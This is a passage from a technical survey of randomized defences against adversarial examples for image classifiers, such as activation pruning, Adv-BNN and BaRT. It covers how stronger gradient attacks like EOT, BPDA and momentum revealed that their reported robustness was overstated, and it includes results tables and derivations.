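The method mostly keeps large activations, so it works on a trained network without retraining. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3% when the number of draws equalled the number of activations. Dhillon and colleagues tested the defence with an iterative attack that averaged gradients over ten random prunings at every step. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy was 76.7% with pruning and 31.0% without it.

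The same paper reports that perturbations computed on the unpruned network cut the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. A white-box attacker can use those perturbations too, so the white-box accuracy could not be higher than 50.8%, which undermines the 76.7% figure. Dhillon and colleagues explained that the pruned network's gradients were noisier and took far more computation.

Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step, but they first fixed the gradient computation, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015, slightly below 4/255, and to 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule they also used for random resizing, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

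They wrote that the inventors had tested only single-step attacks, but the inventors had also tested an iterative one. That attack and the new one both averaged ten draws, so the number of draws cannot explain the fall in accuracy from about 77% to 9%. The new attack used repaired gradients and took more steps (at least 100, compared with four in the original test at 4/255). The networks also differed, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences. The near-zero divisions probably come from the rescaling formula, whose denominator is tiny for small activations.

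If so, broken gradients may also explain why pruning activations gave different results from the other methods Dhillon and colleagues tried, which they could not explain. They had tried Gaussian noise on the weights, noise on the activations, random pruning of weights and ordinary dropout, which drops all activations with equal probability. None of these gave any real robustness. Random pruning of weights uses the same rescaling formula as pruning activations, but its denominator depends only on the weights, so it stays constant when the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the picture.

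*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that adding small Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights significantly improves robustness, contrary to what Dhillon and colleagues found. However, its title suggests that it tested transferred examples, whereas Dhillon and colleagues let the attacker estimate the noisy network's own gradients.

They also combined pruning with adversarial training. Without pruning, the adversarially trained network kept 67.5% accuracy under a one-step attack at 4/255. Pruning made little difference at small perturbation budgets but added 7.8 percentage points at 16/255 and 7.9 at 32/255. These gains were measured with a one-step attack that used the unrepaired gradients, and Athalye and colleagues reported results only for pruning without adversarial training.

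### Noise in every layer

Random self-ensemble adds Gaussian noise to the picture and to the input of every later convolution layer. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at the picture and 0.1 inside the network. The network trains on ordinary pictures with this noise added. To classify a picture, the network averages the class probabilities from several noisy runs. Liu and colleagues used 50 runs but found that 10 were nearly as accurate.

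They tested the defence with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes the squared size of the perturbation plus $c$ times a term that is large while the predicted label is still correct. With a larger $c$, the attack accepts larger perturbations. At $c=0.03$ the defence kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 8.9% for an undefended network. At $c=0.2$ the figures were 34.8% and 2.2%. The attack accounted for the random noise, but these percentages are not comparable with PGD results because $c$ does not set a limit on the size of the perturbation.

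The Carlini–Wagner attack also makes random defences look stronger than they are, because it stops close to the point where the label changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, tested random self-ensemble as a competitor to their own method. Its accuracy was 91.2% under a Carlini–Wagner attack but 45.8% under ten-step PGD, compared with 36.4% for an undefended network under the same PGD attack. The PGD budget was tiny, about 1.3/255.

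The ablations of Liu and colleagues show that training with noise is essential. Adding the noise only at test time left about 20% accuracy on clean pictures. Adding it only during training cost some accuracy under weaker attacks. Training with noise has an effect of its own, which does not depend on random answers. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average training loss is approximately

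$$L+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_r^2 L\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss without noise and the second term measures how sharply it curves as the noise $r$ changes. Training therefore favours networks whose loss changes gently. The test-time noise then adds averaging and a harder problem for the attacker, and the ablations do not separate these two.

Averaging 50 runs, a form of voting, raised accuracy by about 8 points over sampling a single run under weak attacks, but lowered it under strong ones.

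In the random self-ensemble paper's own comparison, a network adversarially trained on PGD examples was slightly more robust than random self-ensemble, but it took about ten times longer to train.

### Random weights with adversarial training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined the two approaches. In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Adv-BNN gives weight $i$ a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $e^{s_i}$, and in each run draws

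$$w_i=\mu_i+e^{s_i}\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Storing a mean and a standard deviation for each weight doubles the number of parameters. Training adjusts both to reduce the loss on adversarial examples. It also penalises moving the weights' distribution away from a fixed Gaussian, which stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy and an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 31.1%, with nearly equal accuracy on clean images. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended one. On these figures, randomness helped only when combined with adversarial training, where it added 14 points. However, the baseline looks weak, because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a different architecture, kept 45.8% at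 a budget of about 0.031.

The 14 points also depend on the attack, which sampled the weights once at each PGD step. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu and colleagues argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and found that raising the number of steps to 1,000 hardly changed accuracy.

Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* by averaging the gradient over several draws at each step. The test used only the published models for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, because of problems in the published code for the other datasets. All attacks ran for 150 steps, beyond which more steps didn't help.

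| Robust accuracy on STL-10 | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN retrained with averaged gradients, same attack | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Liu and colleagues had reported that Adv-BNN led the ordinary network by 10.2 points at the smaller attack budget, where the ordinary network scored 27.4%. Averaging the gradients removed 7.3 points of this lead. Better tuning of the ordinary network's training removed another 3.2, which left Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. A retrained Adv-BNN regained a small lead, but Zimmermann thought this might come from the choice of training settings. The retrained version was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images.

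The comment does not report how many gradients the attack averaged per step. The 40 draws it mentions are the runs averaged to classify an image. Averaging more gradients might have lowered accuracy further, so 30.3% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

### Why more steps did not replace more draws

Both papers found that averaging made the attack much stronger even after extra steps had stopped helping. A calculation with the earlier example suggests why. The pixel value's true gradient is 0.2 standard deviations, so a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. If each step is a quarter of the budget, the value moves back and forth between its two limits, and its average position is only 47% of the budget in the right direction, however long the attack runs. Averaging 30 draws per step raises this to 95%.

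Much smaller steps would also work. With one draw per step and steps of a fortieth of the budget, the average position is 93%. Accuracy that levels off as the number of steps grows therefore doesn't show that an attack has converged, so the tester also has to vary the step size and the number of draws.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied the number of draws directly. The attacker computes a perturbation from one set of draws, and the classifier answers with another. Let $g$ be the direction in which the answering classifier's margin (its score for the correct label minus that for the best wrong one) falls fastest. If the classifier is linear, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\eta$ fools it only when

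$$\eta\,\|g\|\cos\alpha\;\ge\;\text{margin},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between $g$ and the perturbation. Noisy gradients make this angle larger, and averaging more draws makes it smaller. In experiments on small pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, with one to 100 draws and in some cases 1,000, more draws lowered accuracy for every network they tested.

The number of random draws the defender used per answer hardly mattered. For a Bayesian network on the clothing pictures, going from one draw to 100 raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 85.2%, but accuracy under attack only from 35.8% to 36.5%.

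Däubener and Fischer concluded that an attacker can never fully cancel the effect of randomness, because the classifier that answers is still random and the angle $\alpha$ between its gradient $g$ and the perturbation stays above zero. Their own formula implies, however, that this angle gives no protection on average, at least where the classifier is close to linear. If the attacker averages infinitely many draws, the perturbation points along the mean gradient $\mu$, and the average of $\|g\|\cos\alpha$ is $\|\mu\|$, the same value as for a classifier without noise whose gradient is $\mu$.

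They used the remaining angle to explain a result for parametric noise injection, a 2019 defence by He and colleagues in which the network learns the strength of its own noise. As the attack took more steps, the defended network's accuracy levelled off above that of the same network without noise. Adv-BNN's accuracy had also levelled off, but it lost most of its lead when the attack averaged gradients.

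### Sampling layers and weights

Lee and colleagues built their ensemble from two stored networks of the same design, randomly choosing which network's version of each layer to use. With $L$ layers, this gives $2^L$ combinations. They trained three random combinations at a time, without adversarial examples, and averaged the outputs of ten to classify an image.

When Lee and colleagues attacked a single combination with a budget of about 1.3/255, accuracy was 70.9% under PGD but 65.1% under the weaker one-step method, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Attacking 5, 10 and 15 combinations together reduced accuracy under PGD to 65.3%, 60.9% and 60.2%. With 15 combinations, PGD was stronger than the one-step method. The defence still beat the undefended network's 36.4%, but the budget was only about a sixth of the usual one. Doubling it reduced the defence's accuracy to 39.2% even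 when the attacker used a single combination.

The more recent *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, NeurIPS 2023) reports figures that at first appear much higher. Its defence multiplies the values entering one layer by random weights. Adversarial training sets the mean and standard deviation of those weights. A lower limit on the standard deviations keeps the gradients from different draws dissimilar, and an upper limit protects clean accuracy.

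The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a standard small network. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of gradient-based and query-based attacks.

| Version | One step | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without random weights | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Random weights, no limits | 58.9% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| Random weights, fixed standard deviation | 65.2% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
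| Full method | 66.5% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Most of the gain comes from forcing the randomness to stay large. Learning the standard deviation within limits, instead of fixing it, adds less than two points. As one would expect, the baseline does worst under AutoAttack and best under the one-step method, but the order of the attacks reverses for the full method.

The attack procedure may explain this. Ma and colleagues describe a white-box test in which the attacker draws the random weights once, uses them for every PGD step, and then faces a new draw. The attack can overfit to that one draw, as it could to the 21 fixed resizing patterns. The lower limit on the standard deviation worsens the problem for the attacker, because it is meant to make one draw's gradient a poor guide to another's. An EOT attacker averages gradients over fresh draws at every step and doesn't depend on any single one,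 so the 69.5% under PGD is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against EOT.

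## Many random image transformations: Barrage of Random Transforms

Random resizing makes only one kind of change to a picture, so an attacker's perturbation only has to survive that kind. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, a defence that draws on a pool of 25 image transformations. For each picture, BaRT picks up to ten at random, applies them in random order with random settings, and passes the result to a single network trained on pictures transformed in the same way.

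The pool includes JPEG compression, cropping, swirling, added noise, coarser colours, shifts of hue and brightness, and conversion to greyscale. Ten transformations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, even before their settings vary. As with random resizing, each combination counts as one member of the ensemble, and all members share the same weights.

None of the transformations is a strong defence alone. According to NVIDIA's article *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the researchers could defeat each one with 100% reliability, and earlier attacks had beaten combinations of up to three. Raff and colleagues hoped that a perturbation that survives any single transformation would rarely survive ten at once.

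### The original claim

The article gives the following results on ImageNet, as the share of pictures for which the network's top answer was correct.

| Network | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception-v3, adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

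Raff and colleagues claimed an improvement of up to 24 times over previous work, the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained network they compared against had almost no robustness. Still, 36% would have been a remarkable result on ImageNet at the time. They also tested perturbation budgets of up to 32 (out of 255), four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label never succeeded against ten transformations.

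Their attack used PGD with EOT, averaging 40 random draws at every step, and all the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA multi-processor server. If the 36% was too high, using too few draws was not the obvious reason.

### Gradients for steps that have none

PGD needs to know how a small change in the original picture affects the loss after all ten transformations. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product:

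$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top\cdots J_{10}^\top\,\nabla_z L,$$

where $z$ is the fully transformed picture and $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of the $s$-th transformation. Some transformations have no useful derivatives. Suppose one of them rounds colour values to the nearest tenth. It turns 0.42 into 0.4, and it also turns 0.43 into 0.4, so a small change in the input has no effect on the output. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a single matrix of zeros makes the whole product zero.

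Athalye and colleagues had introduced a way around this problem in 2018, called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the real transformation when it runs the picture through the classifier. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the transformation's derivatives with those of a smooth function that gives similar outputs. If the transformation changes the picture only slightly, this function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker can train a small neural network to imitate the transformation.

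Raff and colleagues trained such imitation networks for most of BaRT's transformations, including many that already had exact derivatives. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested whether this had weakened the attack. The original code and weights were not public, so they rebuilt BaRT with advice from its inventors. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applied ten transformations to each image. Every attack used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, and only the method for computing the gradient varied.

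| Source of the gradients | BaRT, nearly all transformations | BaRT, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever available, otherwise imitation networks | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for every transformation | – | 26.1% |

Using exact gradients reduced the robust accuracy of the nearly complete defence from 52.3% to 25.2%. The imitation networks were a worse approximation than even the identity, which ignores the transformations. In the version with only differentiable transformations, the attacker didn't need an approximation, and using the imitation networks overstated robust accuracy by 39 percentage points.

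One cause is that each output pixel of the imitation networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while the pictures were 224 pixels wide. Cropping and enlarging a picture can move pixels much further than that, so training could not have taught these networks to imitate that transformation. The networks had also learned from untransformed pictures, but during an attack most of them received pictures that earlier transformations had already altered.

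A network can also match a transformation's outputs without matching its derivatives. The networks that Sitawarin and colleagues trained all had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. An error of 0.01 means a typical difference of 0.1 in each colour value, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's perturbation budget.

Errors also build up along the chain. If each imitation network kept 80% of the gradient's alignment with the true direction, and their errors were unrelated, ten in a row would keep about $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. This may help explain why, in the original results, going from five transformations to ten more than doubled accuracy under attack, from 16% to 36%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 65%. Each extra transformation made the defence more random, but it also added another approximate gradient to the attack.

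"Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense" reports checks for signs of a broken attack. The gradients neither vanished nor exploded, but successive steps of PGD pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.016 for ten transformations, compared with 0.28 for none. The paper takes this as evidence that no single perturbation could beat all the combinations of transformations, but very noisy or wrong gradients would produce the same pattern.

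The rows of the table can be compared reliably because only the attack's gradients differ between them. The 25.2% is not a direct correction of the original 36%, because the two tests used different data and different implementations of BaRT.

### A stronger optimizer

BaRT's inventors had chosen the strength of each transformation by eye, so Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether a better selection could make the defence work. They assembled 33 transformations and replaced rounding with a smooth function to make every gradient available. They then tuned either the strength of each transformation or how often it occurred, using Bayesian optimization, which repeatedly trained a classifier, attacked it and used the result to choose the next settings. The final defence averaged the class probabilities over 20 random draws before giving a label.

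The defence now seemed to work against the standard EOT attack, but a stronger attack removed nearly all of its robustness on Imagenette. The perturbation budgets were 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

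The new attack makes four changes to standard EOT. One is to use the same selection and order of transformations for all draws within a step, varying only their settings and whether each one takes effect. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but less noisy, and a new selection at the next step limits the bias. This change alone reduced accuracy on Imagenette from 70.8% to 51.4%.

It also averages the logits over the draws and maximizes the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. With 800 steps, this objective reduced accuracy to 58.3%, while averaging the probabilities and computing the usual loss reduced it to 65.1%. The second version was the weaker attack even though it matches how the defence gives its answers. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that converting logits to probabilities can make the gradients vanish.

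Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to its input, so a gradient can pass through the correction or skip past it. The third change to the attack is to halve the gradient through the correction. Researchers had developed this technique to make adversarial examples transfer better between networks. Attacking a random defence is similar, since an adversarial example is optimized against some random draws and then tested on others.

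The last change is momentum, which carries past gradients forward into later steps. The attack keeps $B$ running totals $v_1,\dots,v_B$, each with its own constant $\mu_b$ between 0 and 1, and updates

$$v_b\leftarrow \mu_b v_b+\mathrm{sign}(\hat g),\qquad \delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta+\frac{a}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}v_b,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\Big).$$

A gradient from $j$ steps ago has weight $\mu_b^j$, so each total effectively covers roughly the last $1/(1-\mu_b)$ steps, which is 10 steps for $\mu_b=0.9$ and 100 steps for $\mu_b=0.99$. Momentum thus averages over the defence's randomness across steps, as EOT does within a step. Suppose two gradient estimates have a cosine similarity of only 0.016 because they share a weak common direction but are mostly noise. A single estimate then has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with that direction, while the average of 100 estimates has about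 0.79, as long as the direction stays the same.

Momentum made a large difference. Without it, the other three changes left accuracy at about 51%, no lower than fixing the order of the transformations had achieved with the ordinary loss. With momentum but without the new loss and the rescaled gradients, accuracy fell to 23%. The full combination reached 6.3%. With momentum, the new loss and the rescaling together therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points, but the contribution of the new loss without momentum is unclear.

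These results also show a limit of the usual check on EOT, which is to raise the number of draws per step and see whether accuracy keeps falling. With 200 steps, accuracy under standard EOT was 74.8% with 5 draws per step, 74.5% with 10 and 76.1% with 20. A tester would have concluded that the attack had converged, although accuracy could fall to 6.3%. The new attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

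AutoAttack did even worse than standard EOT. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the classifier misclassifies a picture, which saves time against a deterministic classifier. A randomized classifier may misclassify the picture once by chance and be right on the next draw, so the attack stops with a weak perturbation. Stopping early may also have contributed to the high accuracy under AutoAttack reported for the random weights of Ma and colleagues.

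On CIFAR-10 the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for an undefended network and 45.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Combining the transformations with adversarial training gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette, where adversarial training alone gave 37.1%. The combined training used 50 attack steps per picture, far fewer than the attack needs to succeed, because thousands of steps would have taken too much computation. The network therefore learned only from weak adversarial examples, and a better-trained random defence might do better.

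Momentum also features in *MIME*, the momentum iterative method over expectation, which *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) introduced for randomized defences such as BaRT, as part of a study of mixing different defences. In its basic form, momentum combined with EOT uses a single running total:

$$g\leftarrow\mu g+\hat g_K,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+a\,\mathrm{sign}(g),-\epsilon,\epsilon\big).$$

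Here $\hat g_K$ is the usual EOT estimate for the current step, and $g$ adds the gradients from earlier steps. The attack's success depends heavily on $\mu$, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best value changed with the dataset and the transformations. One standard form of momentum made their attack worse after 800 steps, leaving 65.3% accuracy instead of 58.3%. They used several running totals because this made the result much less sensitive to the choice of constants.

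### Defences that fall without averaging

Sitawarin and colleagues showed that standard EOT can be too weak. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attacks on many random defences do not require it. They repeated published attacks on five defences with one random draw per step instead of many, and adjusted only the number and size of the steps. Three of the defences date from 2018: the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, stochastic activation pruning, and a set of input transformations by Guo and colleagues. The other two, by Xiao and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues, were among those Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

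| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Attack success | Steps without EOT | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

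For random resizing, an attack using 200 gradients per picture was as effective as one using 30,000. Even with one draw per step, PGD uses a new random pattern at each step, so changing the pattern between steps seems to have mattered more than averaging within each step.

For the last two defences, removing EOT reduced the computation by less or not at all. The attack on the defence of Roth and colleagues needed 4,000 gradients with or without EOT, and was slightly less successful without it. In that case the attacker can spread the random draws over more steps but must still compute as many gradients.

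Gao and colleagues also tested a simple defence that rotates each picture randomly by up to 90 degrees in either direction. They limited perturbations to 8/255 and allowed the attacks 50 gradients per picture. An attack using ten steps with five draws per step and one using fifty steps with one draw per step both succeeded on 100% of ImageNet pictures. When the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label, both succeeded on 99.0%. The two attacks did equally well because many small steps already average over mild randomness.

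EOT did help against more random defences. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, which can also yield a mathematical guarantee of robustness. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), PGD with one draw per step did well if it ran for enough steps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded on 40.3% of pictures when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. Gao and colleagues therefore do not advise against EOT, but they recommend tuning a standard attack first, because if that attack succeeds, the defence is not random enough to stop standard attacks.

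### Robustness that disappears with training

A defender could respond by adding more randomness, as BaRT does. But a network trained only on unaltered pictures will misclassify many that are swirled, noisy or recoloured, so the defender also has to train it on transformed pictures. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection that the randomness provided.

The classifier $F$ is invariant to the random transformations $t_r$ if $F(t_r(x))=F(x)$ for every draw $r$ and every input $x$, including adversarial examples. Perfect invariance makes the defence useless, because transforming an adversarial example would not change the label the classifier gives it. Training on transformed images pushes the classifier towards this invariance.

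Gao and colleagues worked this out exactly for a one-dimensional problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. It is correct with probability $\Phi(1)$ without an attack and $\Phi(1-\epsilon)$ against an attacker who can shift $x$ by $\epsilon$.

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ to the input. With $\Phi_\sigma(u)=\Phi\big(u/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)$, accuracy without and with an attack becomes

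$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi_\sigma(0)+\Phi_\sigma(2)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\big[\Phi_\sigma(-\epsilon)+\Phi_\sigma(2-\epsilon)\big].$$

Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate for the average shift. This move changes these values to $\Phi_\sigma(1)$ and $\Phi_\sigma(1-\epsilon)$. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier. The table gives the values for $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$.

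| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Threshold retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the values in the last column. These rise when the defence adds the shift, then fall back to where they started as training and voting restore the classifier's accuracy. They prove that in this setting every gain in invariance reduces the robustness the defence provides.

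The middle column gives robust accuracy in the usual sense, which the defence never improves. The random shift makes the classifier wrong on many inputs before any attack, and the apparent gain arises because the last column leaves those inputs out. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the observed robustness of random pre-processing to errors, whereas adversarial training does not introduce errors on purpose.

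They then looked for the trade-off in real networks. They took a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of Imagenette pictures correctly and put a reduced version of BaRT in front of it, with up to six transformations. They attacked this classifier with a budget of 8/255, before and after fine-tuning it on transformed pictures, and determined its predictions by majority vote over 500 draws. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on transformed clean pictures above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. In tests at intermediate stages of fine-tuning, accuracy and the attack's success rate rose together.

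Randomized smoothing showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, an attack aimed at a chosen label almost never worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more. After fine-tuning, it succeeded much more often, though the defence still had some effect.

The attack's low success rate before fine-tuning is harder to interpret than a high one would have been. A network confused by the transformations gives an attacker poor gradients and unstable labels, so part of the early robustness may have been due to a weak attack. A defender would use the fine-tuned version, since BaRT's published accuracy on clean images also depends on such training, and that version had almost no robustness in this test.

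The theorem does not rule out every random transformation as a defence. A network could be invariant to a transformation on ordinary images but not on adversarial ones. Clean accuracy would then stay high while adversarial perturbations lost their effect. Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future defences.

Diffusion-based purification pursues this goal by adding random noise to a picture and then removing it in many small steps with a generative network that has learned what real pictures look like. The process is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. Gao and colleagues count the best-known version, DiffPure, among random pre-processing defences, but they considered its robustness hard to establish because the process is complicated and takes so much computation. The attacks on BaRT suggest that a convincing test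 needs exact gradients through the entire denoising process, fresh noise at each attack step, and enough steps and draws for the attack to converge.

In a shorter account of the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that random pre-processing stops white-box attackers, apart from the guarantees of randomized smoothing. They suggest randomizing over different parts of a task instead. To recognize a spoken keyword, for example, one classifier might use low frequencies and another high ones. A perturbation that fools one may not affect the other, and the attacker would have to divide the same budget between them. BaRT's members cannot differ as much in this way, because a single network classifies every transformed image with the same weights.

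## A random choice between two networks: Boosted Adversarial Training

A defender who trains two networks, instead of randomly perturbing one, can make one of them good at the inputs on which the other fails. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the strongest case for this approach in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, adding a suitable second classifier and choosing between the two at random improves on any single classifier. They then trained such a pair of networks, which seemed to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 13 percentage points.

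### The game between defender and attacker

Pinot and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a game between two players, and for simplicity they assume only two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The defender chooses a classifier $h$. The attacker chooses a rule $\phi$ that moves every input by at most $\epsilon$ and may depend on the input's true label $y$. The attacker's gain is the share of inputs that $h$ then gets wrong. The game is zero-sum, because the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. The defender moves first and wants to solve

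$$\min_h\;\max_\phi\;P\big(h(\phi_y(x))\neq y\big).$$

A player's best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other player. The attacker's best response to $h$ is the most damaging attack on $h$, and the defender's best response to $\phi$ is the classifier with the fewest errors on the inputs that $\phi$ produces. If a classifier and an attack are best responses to each other, neither player gains by changing, and the pair is a pure equilibrium, where "pure" means that neither player randomizes.

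Such an equilibrium can exist if the attacker is not penalised for perturbing inputs. In the one-dimensional problem from the previous section, the classes are centred on $+1$ and $-1$, the classifier returns the sign of the input, and the attacker can shift inputs by 0.5. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class, including inputs that stay correctly classified and inputs that were already misclassified. The classes are then centred on $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the best boundary between them is still 0.

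Pinot and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic. Against a self-driving car, it would have to alter every picture the camera might receive, including all those where the change achieves nothing. They therefore charge the attacker a small cost. In one version the attacker pays $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, for every input it alters, so its score is

$$P\big(h(\phi_y(x))\neq y\big)-\lambda\,P\big(\phi_y(x)\neq x\big).$$

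In another version the cost is $\lambda$ times the average distance by which the attacker moves the inputs.

With either penalty, the attacker's best response changes only correctly classified inputs within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The defender's best response gives each region the label most common there after the attack.

These two facts rule out a pure equilibrium. The strip just inside the positive side of the boundary, within the attacker's reach, contains many positive inputs and a few negative ones that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker moves all the positive inputs out of the strip and leaves the negative ones alone, because moving them would incur a penalty and gain nothing. In the example, the strip from 0 to 0.5 loses its 15.0% of the positive inputs and keeps its 9.2% of the negative ones. The best label for the strip is now $-1$, but the classifier still outputs $+1$,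 so it is not a best response to the best attack against it. The same argument applies to every classifier.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never be a perfect defence, because once the network has adapted to one attack, a different attack becomes optimal. Their theorem does not quantify how much the attacker gains by switching. It also assumes that both classes can occur everywhere in the input space, which is doubtful for photographs, because a clear picture of a truck is practically never labelled "dog".

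### How a second classifier can help

Pinot and colleagues use a drawing of two groups of points separated by a straight boundary to illustrate the advantage of randomizing. Eight attacks succeed in pushing a point across the boundary. Adversarial training bends the boundary outwards around some of the threatened points. This prevents five attacks but makes four new ones possible, so seven succeed. The randomized ensemble uses the original boundary half of the time, and the other half it uses a classifier that gives the opposite label in part of the zone near that boundary. Six of the original attacks now work only half of the time, which prevents three on average. Three new attacks also work half of the time, which adds 1.5, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

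The drawing shows how to count the gains and losses, but other arrangements of points would give other totals. The general result starts from any classifier $h_1$. Let $\phi$ be an optimal attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the defender's best response to $\phi$. The ensemble draws $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$. When the attacker pays $\lambda$ per altered input, Pinot and colleagues prove that its best score against the ensemble is strictly lower than against $h_1$ alone for every $\alpha$ with

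$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

A similar result holds for the distance-based cost, with a different range of weights. In both results, the attacker is deterministic and chooses one altered version of each input.

The one-dimensional example illustrates the theorem. The classifier $h_1$ returns the sign of the input, and $h_2$ agrees with it except within 0.5 of the boundary, where it gives the opposite label. The table shows the attacker's best score for inputs of class $+1$ when $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.85$. By symmetry, the averages are the same for class $-1$.

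| Original position of the input | Share of inputs | $h_1$, cost 0.2 | Ensemble, cost 0.2 | $h_1$, no cost | Ensemble, no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 6.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 9.2% | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 19.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
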